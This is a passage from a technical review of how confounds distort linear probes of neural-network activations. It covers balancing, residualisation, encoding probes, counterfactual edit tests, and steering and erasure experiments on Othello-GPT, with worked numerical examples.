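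To balance the data, they removed people until the correlation between brain size and gender was no longer significant. This left 117 people for the grey-matter scans and 131 for the white-matter scans. The classifier often performed better, although it had 40–46% less data.

To find out why, they simulated 1,000 data sets and examined the one with the largest increase, from 58.9% to 80.1%. Balancing had removed mostly hard cases from this data set. The classifier got 75% of the removed examples wrong, compared with 20% of those that remained. The same was true of the real scans, though the simulated example was chosen to be extreme.

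A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the activation contains only the reading $T - 0.5N + n$, and $T$ and $N$ agree 90% of the time:

| Test examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| $T$ and $N$ agree | 69.1% |
| $T$ and $N$ disagree | 93.3% |
| Original mix | 71.6% |
| Balanced mix | 81.2% |

Balancing mainly discards examples in which $T$ and $N$ agree, and these are harder to classify. Accuracy therefore rises by almost ten points, although the activations and the classifier are the same. Snoek and colleagues call this a positive bias. The higher accuracy is correct for a population in which $T$ and $N$ are unrelated, but not for the population the data came from. Scoring the discarded examples too would reveal the difference.

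Researchers who probe language models can often write new examples of the rare combinations instead of discarding examples of the common ones. That avoids losing data, but the new dataset may still be easier or harder than the original.

### When residualising pushes accuracy below chance

Snoek and colleagues also subtracted the effect of brain size from all scans before splitting them into training and test sets. The classifier then performed significantly below chance in all of the white-matter analyses and some of the grey-matter ones.

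Simulations with no signal reproduced this. Accuracy should have been 50%, but it fell as the confound became more strongly correlated with the target and as the number of features (entries in the data) grew. With 1,000 features and a confound identical to the target, the classifier got every example wrong.

Eight numbers are enough to see the cause. Suppose that after the subtraction, one feature has these values:

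| Class | Values | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| B | −3, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

Both averages must be 0 because the confound is identical to the class. If we hold out the 3 and the −3 for testing, the remaining A values average −1 and the remaining B values average 1, so a probe learns that high values mean B and gets both test examples wrong. If we hold out a −1 from A and a 1 from B instead, the remaining averages are ⅓ and −⅓, so the probe learns that high values mean A and is again wrong on both. Since each class sums to zero over the whole data set, any difference between the classes in the training part reverses in the test part.

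The remedy is to fit the regression on the training examples of each fold and apply it unchanged to the test examples. If $C$ holds the confound and a column of ones,

$$\hat\beta = (C_{\text{train}}^\top C_{\text{train}})^{-1} C_{\text{train}}^\top X_{\text{train}}, \qquad X_{\text{test}}' = X_{\text{test}} - C_{\text{test}}\,\hat\beta.$$

The test examples then no longer have to compensate for the training examples. In the simulations without signal, accuracy returned to about 50% for every correlation and number of features. For the brain scans, performance was lower than without correction but still significantly above chance. The journal version (2019) concludes that, of the methods tested, only regression inside each fold appears to control for confounds appropriately. In *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, More et al. also found that regression inside each fold predicted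 performance on new data better than regression on the whole data set, but they got mixed results when the new data followed a different distribution.

Sahoo and colleagues do not report which version they used, but either would have removed the label. Their score was at chance and not far below it, which fits regression inside each fold.

Regression inside folds avoids linking the training and test data, but it doesn't restore the part of the target that the confound predicts. It also removes only linear effects, so a non-linear probe may still find the confound. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) describes how the subtraction can even add information about the confound. Suppose a feature takes only whole numbers and we subtract $0.1N$. Every value now ends in a fraction that reveals $N$. A decision tree can use that fraction, but a linear probe can't, because the subtraction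 leaves no linear relation between $N$ and the feature in the training data.

In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, two measures of cognitive performance became easier to predict after sex, age and education were removed as confounds. The paper attributes this, probably correctly, to leakage. According to the paper, leakage is most likely when there are many features and the confounds correlate strongly with the target. Both conditions are common in work on probes.

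### Restricting the questions to remove a confound

Using only part of the data can hide which variable a probe reads, as it did when probes for Othello discs were given only Black's turns. A subset can also serve as a control if the nuisance variable is fixed within it while the target still varies.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used it this way when training probes to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Many question sets mix easy questions about older facts with questions about events after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. The model gets most of the questions about later events wrong, so a probe for correctness may only detect that the question mentions a recent year.

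Keeping only questions from before the cutoff removes this cue, but it can leave too few wrong answers. Kazei therefore built ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions that includes 153 about obscure facts from before the cutoff. Qwen3-1.7B got two-thirds of these wrong. It answered 47.3% of all 296 pre-cutoff questions correctly, so right and wrong answers are nearly balanced.

Kazei compared each probe with the best of four baselines that had no access to the activations. These used the wording of the question and, in some cases, its subject and how difficult the annotator expected it to be. The accuracies in per cent were:

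| What the probe predicts | Questions | Most common class | Best baseline | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not | all 784 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Correct or not | 296 from before the cutoff | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 |
| Correct or not | 153 obscure ones from before the cutoff | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | 393 from after the cutoff | 62.6 | 77.4 | 87.0 |

On the 296 older questions, the probe is 32 points more accurate than always guessing the most common class, and the cutoff can't explain that gap. But it is only 3 points more accurate than the best baseline, a difference within the variation between folds. Restricting the questions removed the cutoff as a confound but left others. Subject alone is a strong cue, because the model answered 77% of the older history questions correctly but only 27% of those about cinema. Guessing "correct" for history and culture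 and "wrong" for science and cinema would be right 71% of the time.

The restriction also rules out studying the model's refusals, because all 147 were on questions from after the cutoff. To compare refusals with wrong answers, Kazei instead kept only the questions from after the cutoff. On these, the probe beat the best baseline by 9.6 points, several times the variation between folds.

The weak result for correctness may be specific to the model. On samples from two other question sets, probes on Llama 3.2 3B beat the best baseline by 21 and 25 points. The ConfabQA questions also came from 21 files of templates, and the experiments did not use grouped splits, so near-duplicates could appear in both the training and test sets. Kazei expects this overlap to help the baselines at least as much as the probe, but did not test it.

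### Predicting the activation from several variables

Residualising on $N$ alone attributes to $N$ everything it shares with the target. A regression that includes both variables can divide the credit between them. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) do this with an encoding probe, which reverses the usual direction of probing by predicting the activation from a set of known features of the input. They fit the probe with all the features, then refit it with one group left out at a time and measure how much the unexplained share of the activation's variance increases.

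In the model with two variables, regressing on $T$ and $N$ together recovers $u$ and $v$ if there is enough data and $r$ is not $\pm 1$. Leaving out $T$ raises the unexplained variance by $(1 - r^2)\lVert u \rVert^2$, because $N$ accounts for the rest of $T$'s contribution. With $r = 0.8$, this is 36% of the variance that $T$ contributes on its own. With $r = 1$, leaving out either variable alone doesn't change the unexplained variance, but leaving out both raises it. An encoding probe would therefore have shown that benchmark and reasoning type are interchangeable in Sahoo and colleagues' data. Residualising instead gives a score at chance, which looks like evidence that there is no reasoning feature.

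Shen and colleagues first applied the method to wav2vec2, a speech model. Ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. But leaving out the phonetic features made the reconstructed activations less accurate than leaving out the speaker did, both in the original model and in a version fine-tuned to transcribe speech. In the top layers of a version fine-tuned to identify speakers, phonetic features contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction, although an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds with some success. So a variable can be easy to decode even if it explains very little of the variance in the activations.

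Shen and colleagues' second question is closer to the problem of confounding. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe for grammar may only be recognising words. The reconstruction used both grammatical features and the context-free fastText word vectors. Leaving out the grammatical features made it worse in wav2vec2 and in BERT, a text model, even with the word vectors still included. They conclude that grammar contributes separately.

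That conclusion depends on how completely the word vectors capture the words' identity. If they miss something that part of speech helps to predict, the regression will attribute it to grammar. Shen and colleagues also warn that the size of a feature group's contribution depends on its richness and number of dimensions. Their regression is linear and can't separate the listed features from correlated ones they didn't include.

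The encoding probe describes how the network stores variables, but it doesn't show which variables an existing decoding probe's score tracks. For Othello, one could regress the activations on the states of all 64 squares at once. This would estimate the directions for C3 and D3, each with the other squares held constant, so it could show whether the network stores the two squares along overlapping directions, which the angle between two ordinary probes can't show. The estimates would still absorb anything else that correlates with a square's state, such as how recently a player flipped its disc.

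## Holding the target fixed while something else changes

Baselines, balanced samples and regressions are ways to infer what a probe's score depends on from how variables vary together across examples. A more direct test is to change the nuisance variable in one input, keep the target fixed and check whether the score changes. Isolation means that the score does not change. Since the rest of the input is also fixed, the experimenter need not measure the other variables that usually accompany the nuisance.

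*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) builds a theory on such pairs of inputs. The second input is often unavailable, so the paper also derives signs of invariance that researchers can check in ordinary data. Training a predictor to show these signs can make it partially invariant, but a method that works for one causal structure may fail for another.

### Three measures of dependence

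Klein measures dependence on a nuisance variable $N$ in three ways:

- Leakage is how well the score $s$ predicts $N$ among examples with the same target value, averaged over the two classes: $\frac{1}{2}\sum_t \lvert \mathrm{AUROC}(s \to N \mid T=t) - 0.5 \rvert$. It ranges from 0 to 0.5.
- Disagreement accuracy is the AUROC for the target on only those examples where $T$ and $N$ disagree.
- Nuisance sensitivity, introduced earlier as the score's shift relative to the class gap, is now an average over edits that flip only $N$. A positive sign means that the score moved the way the training correlation would predict.

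For the earlier example in which $T$ and $N$ agree 90% of the time, the measures come out as follows:

| Score | AUROC, original mix | Leakage | AUROC, disagreement cases | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy reading of $T$ alone | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Best combination of that reading and $N$ | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.10 |
| $T + 0.5N$, without noise | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Disagreement cases show the second probe's dependence on $N$ but not the third's, because the third gives $N$ too little weight to overturn $T$. A score of $-N$ would also be perfect on these cases, so Klein treats them as a stress test. Leakage shows the third probe's dependence on $N$, but it would be just as high for $T + 0.001N$, since without noise even a tiny dependence is enough to recover $N$. Leakage can also come from a third variable. If reviews that criticise the food tend to be longer, a probe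 that responds to length will leak the verdict on the food.

Only edits that change the nuisance while holding the target fixed show how far the nuisance itself moves the probe's score. But almost any edit moves the score a little, so Klein compares these edits with placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms and change neither the target nor the nuisance. Klein also reports the average absolute change, because shifts in opposite directions cancel in a signed average.

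### Equally accurate probes with different sensitivities

Klein tested four combinations of target and nuisance:

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Source of the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | verdict on the service | verdict on the food | crowd workers |
| Biographies | surgeon or nurse | gender | language model |
| Product reviews | negative or positive | contains a negation word | language model |
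| Product reviews | negative or positive | writer refers to themselves | language model |

Klein averaged activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it over each text. At each of seven layers, Klein fitted a difference-of-means probe, five logistic probes with different penalties and four probes based on partial least squares, a regression on a few derived components. That makes 70 standard probes per setting and model. Klein fitted each probe on three samples of 2,000 texts, selected so that the target and nuisance agreed in 50%, 70% or 90% of the texts.

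The ranges below are the sensitivities of Qwen probes whose AUROC was within 0.01 of the best:

| Target and nuisance | 50% agreement | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.02 to 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.46 to 0.89 |
| Occupation, gender | −0.04 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.14 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Sentiment, negation | −0.06 to 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Sentiment, first person | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.11 to 0.25 |

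The network and the edits are the same in all three columns, so the increase must come from the probes' training data.

Klein also used a stricter standard, counting probes as equally accurate only if a statistical test showed that their AUROC was within 0.01 of the best probe's. At 90% agreement, nine Qwen probes for service passed. Rewriting the food part of a review moved their scores by 0.54 to 0.83 of the gap between good and bad service. For the eight Gemma probes that passed, the range was 0.25 to 0.63. For occupation, 65 of the 70 Qwen probes passed, and their sensitivity to gender still ranged from 0.09 to 0.42.

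A small difference in accuracy also does not show which probe is less sensitive. Across competitive probes at 90% agreement, the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 for service to +0.38 for occupation, both in Gemma. More accurate probes therefore tended to be less sensitive for service and more sensitive for occupation. Many of the probes are variants of one method, so these correlations describe only this set, not probes in general.

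A probe that responds strongly to its target may not have isolated it either. When an edit reversed the verdict on the service, the scores of the near-best service probes moved by 0.84 to 1.19 times the class gap, but their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

Negation words, one of the two nuisances in the product reviews, appear in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones. First-person references, the other nuisance, are about equally common in both (66% and 68%). At 90% agreement, probes were nevertheless more sensitive to first person (median 0.12–0.17) than to negation (0.05–0.06). A correlation that exists only because of how someone selected the training texts can thus affect a probe at least as much as a natural one.

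Decorrelated training removed most of the directional effect of the edits, but scores still shifted. For service in Qwen, the median signed shift was 0.07 and the median absolute shift was 0.25, compared with 0.06 for placebo edits. Part of that excess may arise because the crowd workers' rewrites changed more text than the placebos did. Overlap between the stored directions for food and service also contributes. Negation edits moved scores by about 0.07–0.09 at any level of training agreement, compared with 0.03 for placebos. With decorrelated training, scores moved in the unexpected direction, mostly when the edit removed a negation. Replacing "not good" with "bad" may strengthen the opinion and so change the target too.

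### Choosing a probe by its disagreement cases

Edits are expensive, but disagreement cases only require nuisance labels. Klein therefore chose probes on separate development data, once by overall AUROC and once by AUROC on disagreement cases, and then measured their sensitivity on the test edits. A third choice added 35 "erased" probes to the candidates. These remove the directions along which the average activation differs with $N$ within each target class, then fit a logistic probe. The results for Qwen at 90% agreement were:

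| Target and nuisance | Chosen by overall AUROC | Chosen by disagreement cases | Same, with erased probes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Sentiment, negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment, first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

In both models, overall AUROC fell by an average of at most 0.012 for the standard probes and 0.007 for the erased ones. Choosing by low leakage was less reliable and made the negation probes slightly more sensitive. None of these methods made the service probe insensitive to food, so choosing well does not remove the need for better training data.

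In another setting, the target was whether an online comment is toxic, and the nuisance was whether it mentions Muslims or LGBTQ people. At 90% agreement, the most accurate probes had an AUROC below 0.5 on disagreement cases. They tended to give harmless comments about these groups higher toxicity scores than toxic comments that mentioned neither. Klein reports this setting separately because the edits were poor, as swapping the group often changed what the comment claimed.

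The quality of the edits limits the other results too. Two language models judged each edit, and Klein kept it only if both accepted it. On restaurant reviews, where human labels exist, this filter raised the share of correct edits from 83% to 94% but discarded half of the correct ones. Two other language models read a sample of the accepted negation edits and judged that 12–22% of them had changed the opinion or a fact, or were broken text. The filter also affects the size of the food effect, but it hardly changes which probes appear more sensitive. Without the filter, the food effect ranges from 0.61 to 1.15 for near-best Qwen probes.

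Each setting also covers only one specified nuisance variable. A service probe that ignores the food might still respond to the length of the review or the writer's politeness, and editing the food sentence would not reveal this.

### Queries with misleading wording

Without matched edits, researchers can still collect inputs whose surface cues suggest the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) did this for requests to an AI assistant. It trained three linear probes on the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model answers. The probes predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it asks the assistant to change something, for example by making a booking.

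On 920 ordinary test queries, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right 94.0% of the time. On 220 misleading queries, they did so 60.5% of the time. In one of the misleading queries, the user states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many cables it lists. The answer is in the query, but the title suggests that the assistant has to look up live data.

Three classifiers that saw only the text fell further, from 83–86% to 36–39%. The probes on three other models scored 58–62% on the misleading queries. So the activations contain information that these text classifiers lack, but the probes still make many more errors when the wording is misleading.

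The misleading cues seem to explain only part of the 34-point drop. Each query has one label that the wording is meant to obscure, and the Llama probes got that label right in 174 of the 220 queries. In 41 of those 174, or 19% of all the misleading queries, they got one of the other two labels wrong. On the ordinary test set, any two of the probes together made errors on at most 5.4%, so the misleading queries seem to be unusual in other ways as well. Testing a plainly worded version of each query, with the same three labels, would separate the effect of the cue from the effect of whatever else is unusual about the query.

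Accuracy also fell by different amounts for different probes. The probe for whether the assistant has to change something was still 97% accurate on queries designed to mislead about that. The probes for outside information and processing were 73% and 67% accurate on their corresponding queries. Choo and colleagues had one language model write the queries and another check them, and fixed the set before testing any probe on it.

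### Training in one context and testing in another

Neuroscientists often use a related test called cross-classification. They train a classifier with some irrelevant property, the context, held fixed, then test it in a different context. For example, they might train it to tell male from female faces seen from the front and test it on faces seen from the side. If it does better than chance, they usually conclude that the brain area represents the target independently of the context.

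That conclusion is too strong, as Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023) argue in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*. Above-chance accuracy only rules out a code that changes completely with the context. They tested this on the primary visual cortex (V1), where earlier research had shown that the coding of a pattern's position depends on the orientation of its stripes. In all five participants, a classifier trained to decode position at one orientation also worked at all the others, with no measurable drop in accuracy. But when they compared the full distributions of the classifier's scores, they found differences between orientations in 17 of 20 analyses.

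Both results can hold for the same probe. For example, the score $T + 0.5N$ classifies every example correctly at both $N = -1$ and $N = +1$, but its scores are 1 higher at $N = +1$. However, when the target was orientation, which was much harder to decode, a drop in accuracy revealed the dependence on position more often than comparing distributions did.

Soto and Narasiwodeyar recommend testing against both extremes. If the classifier transfers and its scores do not detectably change, the code is probably tolerant of the context, but if the scores do change, the result is inconclusive. Part of the problem is specific to brain imaging, where pooling many neurons can make a code that depends entirely on context look invariant. But transfer between contexts is weak evidence of isolation in transformers too.

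Applying the probe trained on Black's turns to White's turns was also a cross-classification. The probe gave reversed answers, and this result was informative because it was a clear failure. If the probe had succeeded, its score could still have depended on whose turn it was.

### Pairs of Othello positions

Othello allows cleaner edits than text because a program can check every square after each move. A researcher can take a partial game, create two versions in which the same player makes different legal moves, and compare the probe's scores. Both versions are the kind of game Othello-GPT trained on.

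The earlier worked position, after F5, F6, E6, F4, E3, C5, already contains most of the comparisons needed. Black is to move, and D4 is white. Five of Black's legal moves are:

| Black's move | Discs flipped | D4 afterwards | Changes next to D4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G5 | F4 | white | none |
| G6 | F5, F6 | white | none |
| C6 | D5 | white | D5 turns black |
| B6 | C5, D4 | black | C5 turns black |
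| C4 | D4, D5 | black | D5 turns black, C4 fills up |

Comparing the boards after moves G5 and C6 is a nuisance edit for D4, because D4 has the same state on both and only one of its eight neighbours, D5, differs. G5 and G6 form a placebo pair, because the resulting boards differ only at squares beyond D4's neighbours. G5 and B6 leave D4 itself with different colours.

All the pairs share the same earlier moves, so they hold fixed the move number, the next player and who placed the disc. Holding fixed who placed the disc matters because the floors in *How High Is 0.6?* showed that this is a strong clue to the disc's colour. One should leave out positions where either move forces a pass, because a pass would reverse the mine/theirs labels.

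Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, built pairs of this kind to test whether Othello-GPT updates a captured disc. They took 1,000 moves that each flipped exactly one disc, 40 at each move number from 10 to 34. The control for each was another legal move from the same position that did not flip that disc, or place or flip any disc on a line through it. After layer 5, the disc's mine-minus-theirs score differed between the two versions by 13.98 on the log-odds scale (interval 13.86 to 14.10).

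The probe therefore responds strongly when its target changes, but this does not show that it has isolated the feature. If a move flips exactly one disc, the new disc must be right next to it, so the two versions also differ in a neighbouring square. A probe that gives weight to that square would show a gap too.

No control can avoid this. When a move flips a disc, the next square towards the newly placed disc holds either that disc or another one that flips too. So a move that changes the target's colour always changes at least one of its neighbours, although a move can change a neighbour without changing the target.

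The reverse pairs, which have the same neighbours but different targets, have to come from different games. One could search millions of random games for pairs of positions with the same move number, player to move and eight neighbours, where the target disc is "mine" in one and "theirs" in the other. The rest of the board would differ, so the comparison has to average over many pairs.

For each probe, one would then divide the shifts by the gap between its average scores for "mine" and "theirs":

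| Neighbour changes, target fixed | Target changes, neighbours fixed | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No larger than placebo | Large | The probe isolates the square from that neighbour |
| Consistent shift towards the neighbour's new colour | Large | The score mixes the two squares |
| Larger than placebo, but in both directions | Large | The neighbour's effect depends on the rest of the position |
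| Any | Small | The probe's accuracy comes mostly from other squares |

The third pattern is likely when the change fills an empty neighbour, because an empty neighbour favours the disc's original colour, whichever that was. The signed average could then be near zero even though the probe uses the cue.

A consistent shift could come from either the probe or the network. In early layers, Othello-GPT's estimate of a square sometimes follows a rough rule about the square's neighbours, and a probe that read this estimate accurately would shift with it. One could retrain the probe on positions where neighbouring colours match only half the time and repeat the test. If the shift disappears, it came from the correlation in the probe's training data. If it persists, the likely causes are overlapping directions or the network's estimate, which should improve in later layers.

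The same pairs would also help explain a result from the 6 × 6 replication, *othello gpt 0* (2025), in which the probe trained only on occupied squares was less accurate than the difference probe. If the difference probe is more accurate because it uses neighbouring colours, its output should shift more than the other probe's when a neighbour flips, and its advantage should shrink or reverse on discs that differ in colour from most of their neighbours. If its output shifts less, it is better at both reading and isolating colour.

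### Pairs that legal play rules out

No matter how many games one searches, no two positions at the same move number can differ only in whether one square, such as C3, is empty or occupied. Every move adds one disc, so all positions at the same move number have the same number of discs. If C3 is empty in one and occupied in another, some other square must differ too.

The capture rules make other pairs impossible. If the corner A1 and its neighbour A2 are occupied while its other two neighbours, B1 and B2, are empty, the discs on A1 and A2 always have the same colour. Whoever played A1 must have flipped A2, because every move flips at least one disc and B1 and B2 have never held one. A2 can flip back only along the edge, which would require an opposing disc on A1. A probe for A1 that reads only A2 is therefore perfectly accurate in these positions, and no legal pair of them can show that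 it ignores A1.

One could feed the network an illegal list of moves instead, but that changes more than the nuisance variable. Cao and colleagues trained a linear probe on Othello-GPT's activations to classify the latest move as legal or illegal, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94. A shift after an illegal move might therefore come from the illegality.

Different rules could also make the test possible, since the same list of moves can produce different boards in the Othello variants that Chawla and colleagues trained networks on. In the variant that deletes captured discs, a player can place a disc next to any disc of their own colour. White could play A1 next to a white disc on B2, and Black could later capture and remove the disc on B2 by flanking it with A2 and C2. This can leave a white A1 beside a black A2, with B1 and B2 empty. The test could then be run, but only on a network that had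 learned this variant, where the colours of neighbouring discs are correlated differently than in ordinary Othello.

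## Changing the activations along the probe's direction

The rules of Othello limit which pairs of positions exist, but researchers can also change the activation directly, without changing the input. They run the network on a game, alter the activation at one or more layers, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. If the probe's direction carries a variable that the network uses, the output should change to match the edit.

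### Adding a direction and erasing one

Let $h$ be the activation and $w$ the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The two basic operations are

$$h_{\text{add}} = h + \alpha w, \qquad h_{\text{erase}} = h - (w \cdot h)\,w.$$

Adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation changes the probe's score by $\alpha$. This tests how the network behaves when the activation looks as though the variable had a different value.

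Erasure gives every example the same probe score. Measuring the network's output after erasure shows whether the network needed whatever lay along $w$. Training a new probe on the erased activations shows whether the same information was also available in other directions.

Almost any change to an activation can affect the output a little, so both operations need a control, such as a change of the same size in a random direction. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), for example, calls a variable causal only if editing along the probe's direction changes the answer more than matched control edits do.

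### Clean edits from probes that do not isolate

Suppose the activation is $h = C u_C + D u_D$, where $C$ and $D$ are the colours of C3 and D3 (each $+1$ or $-1$), and the directions $u_C$ and $u_D$ have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8. Assume also that later layers read the two colours without mixing them up. Compare two probes for C3:

| Probe's direction | Its score | Change in $C$ when we add twice the direction | Change in $D$ |
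|---|---|---|---|
| $u_C$ | $C + 0.8D$ | +2 | 0 |
| $u_C - 0.8u_D$ | $0.36C$ | +2 | −1.6 |

Adding the direction $u_C$ flips C3 from $-1$ to $+1$ without changing D3, even though the probe along $u_C$ does not isolate C3. The other probe isolates C3 perfectly, but adding its direction also flips the sign of D3 when D3 is $+1$, changing it to $-0.6$.

This is the difference between a filter and an activation pattern that Haufe and colleagues described. A clean edit is evidence that the direction matches how the network stores the variable. It shows that the probe's score doesn't depend on the neighbour only if the stored directions don't overlap. Showing only that an edit changes the predicted moves is weaker evidence, because adding $u_C + 0.5u_D$ would change them too, partly by changing D3.

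### Flipping and removing discs

Nanda and colleagues tested adding the probe's directions to the activations in 1,000 cases. Each case paired a partial game with a target board that differed from the real one in one square. To flip a disc, they added the "mine" or "theirs" direction at every layer. To remove a disc, which they call erasing, they added the "empty" direction.

If $N$ moves are legal on the target board, they took the network's $N$ highest-ranked moves and counted the illegal ones among them plus the legal ones missing. For comparison, they also report the method of Li and colleagues, which adjusts the activation by gradient descent until a non-linear probe gives the desired answer. The average errors were:

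| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient descent on a non-linear probe | Adding the linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Both lists contain $N$ moves, so every illegal move on the network's list takes the place of a legal one and counts as two errors. An average of 0.10 errors therefore means that at least 95% of the flips produced exactly the right set of moves. For removals, the figure is at least 99%.

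These results put a limit on how far the edits spread. In the worked position after F5, F6, E6, F4, E3, C5, with Black to move, flipping D4 to black keeps all six of Black's legal moves and adds D6 and G7. If the edit also flipped D5, C4, C6 and D6 would be illegal and B5 would be legal. Flipping any of D4's other four occupied neighbours along with it would also change the legal moves.

The column without an edit gives a rough bound. There, the network's board is wrong by one disc and the average error is about 2.7. If an accidental flip causes as much error, an error of 0.10 means there was at most one accidental flip in about 27 edits.

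The count would miss weaker spills. An edit that moved D5 from $-1$ to $-0.2$ would leave it white, so the legal moves would stay the same. The count also misses changes to discs that don't affect any legal move, and it doesn't measure how probable the moves are. In unedited games, Nanda found log-probabilities of about −2 for legal moves and −11 for illegal ones, or roughly 14% and 0.002%. A newly legal move that reached only −4, or 2%, could still rank among the top $N$.

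Repeating the push at every layer may also hide a weakness in the edit. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that the network may still use information from earlier layers or repair its computation after an edit.

Late in the game, the network often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes read the whole board correctly. The board directions still matter at this stage, since edits along them after move 30 reduced the average error from 1.988 to 0.112. Edits were less successful for whether the latest move flipped a disc. The probe for this variable was accurate, but subtracting the "flipped" direction for a flipped disc only reduced the error from 1.686 to 0.486.

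Nanda's earlier case studies gave less consistent results. Nanda edited only one layer, usually layer 4, by reversing the activation's component along the colour direction and multiplying it by a factor of up to 16. The first attempt worked with a factor of 1, but the success of later ones depended on the factor, and one worked well only after Nanda switched to layer 3. Flipping both F5 and F6 to make G6 illegal had a weaker and more fragile effect. The model also tended to give newly legal moves lower probabilities than moves that were already legal.

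Nanda suspects that the network computes the board across several layers. The network was also trained with dropout, which encourages redundancy by randomly switching off some of its parts. The directions came from a probe trained on layer 6 using only Black's turns, so they may not have been the best ones for layer 4.

### Edits that spread to other squares

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin describes an edit to one square that spread to another. Baldwin trained a new copy of Othello-GPT and changed A1 from white to black in a position where this should not have affected the legal moves. The board probes then showed B2 as black too, and the network gave the legal move B4 a low probability. Since the predicted moves also changed, the edit must have affected more than the probe's reading of B2.

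Baldwin leaves open whether the network stores the two squares along overlapping directions or the probe for A1 learned to use B2 as a clue. The colour of B2 gives some evidence. If the probe had isolated A1 despite overlapping storage, the edit would have pushed B2 towards white, as in the table for C3 and D3. The edit pushed B2 towards black, which is consistent with a probe that uses B2 as a clue, or with later layers that don't distinguish the two squares. The strength of the edit also matters, because an overlap of 0.2 is enough to flip B2 when the push is five times as large as A1 needs.

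Baldwin also replaced the whole board at once, using the pseudo-inverse of the probe's weight matrix to compute an activation that gives the desired scores for all 64 squares. In the two-square example, this would recover the clean editing directions $u_C$ and $u_D$ from the isolating probes. Over roughly 28,000 edits, the network's predictions fitted the new board best when the activation was replaced after layer 4 or 5, although the probes were most accurate in layer 6.

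In a further experiment, Baldwin trained a network on games in which the players favoured one corner of the board, and a probe identified the corner with 99% accuracy. But the same kind of probe reached 93% on a network trained only on unbiased games, which did not need to represent a favourite corner. The probe's high accuracy is misleading because the discs on the board are mostly enough to identify the corner.

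Adding the direction for another corner could change the network's top move, but the original top move stayed more probable than the remaining legal moves. Adding more of the direction made legal and illegal moves about equally probable. The edit also immediately disrupted the board position that the board probes decoded, so the direction had not separated the players' preference from the position of the discs.

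### The erasure test on Othello-GPT

Singh and colleagues used erasure to test whether Othello-GPT holds more than one linear copy of the board. After they removed a square's two probe directions, a newly trained probe reached 33% accuracy, compared with 99.4% before. They describe this as no better than random and as confirmation that the representation is unique.

But a new probe could score above 33% even if the target's representation were unique. In the earlier model $Tu + Nv + \varepsilon$, suppose erasure removes the target's term $Tu$ completely. The new probe can still read the neighbour $N$, and if $T$ and $N$ agree 90% of the time, it can be 90% accurate. In Othello-GPT, the neighbours are still represented after the erasure, and their states correlate with the target's.

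A probe refitted to activations with no linear information about the square should still be more than 33% accurate. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for complete linear erasure, calls a variable linearly guarded if no linear predictor of it has a lower loss than the best constant predictor. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a probe refitted to activations that meet this condition gives every example the same score. The probe would then always predict the square's most common state, which is correct about half the time.

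There are at least two ways to get one third:

- The accuracy may be an average over the three states with equal weight. Any constant answer then scores exactly 33.3%.
- The retraining may have failed. If the probe guesses each state equally often and at random, it is right a third of the time however common the states are.

The 34–37% that Nanda and colleagues report for an untrained network is similarly low. They describe their probe as a matrix of weights with no constant term, as do Singh and colleagues. This could make it harder for a probe to default to predicting the most common state, although a component of the activation that hardly varies can act as a constant term.

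Erasing a trained probe's direction once also tends to leave information behind, because the probe's weights usually differ from the direction that stores the variable. Suppose a network stores $T$ only along the direction $(1, 1)$, with noise of standard deviation 1 in the first entry and 2 in the second. The best probe has weights $(1, 0.25)$ and is right 86.8% of the time. After we erase that direction, a new probe is still right 64.5% of the time.

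If the 33% is an equal-weight average from a properly trained probe, it would suggest that the original probe had not isolated its square. A linear probe does no better than a constant guess only if the three states have the same average activation. The two erased directions must then have contained all the differences between those averages, including the part that comes from correlated neighbours. In the model with one neighbour and perpendicular $u$ and $v$, the probe must therefore point along $u + rv$, where $r$ is the correlation, so its score changes with $N$.

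Separate accuracies for the three states would show which measure Singh and colleagues used. Removing two random directions would test the retraining, because the new probe should still be about 99% accurate afterward.

### Decodable information that a network does not use

Researchers had already found large gaps between what a probe can decode and what a network uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, but probes could still tell past from present with 78–83% accuracy, about the same as for networks trained on equally many sentences of both tenses.

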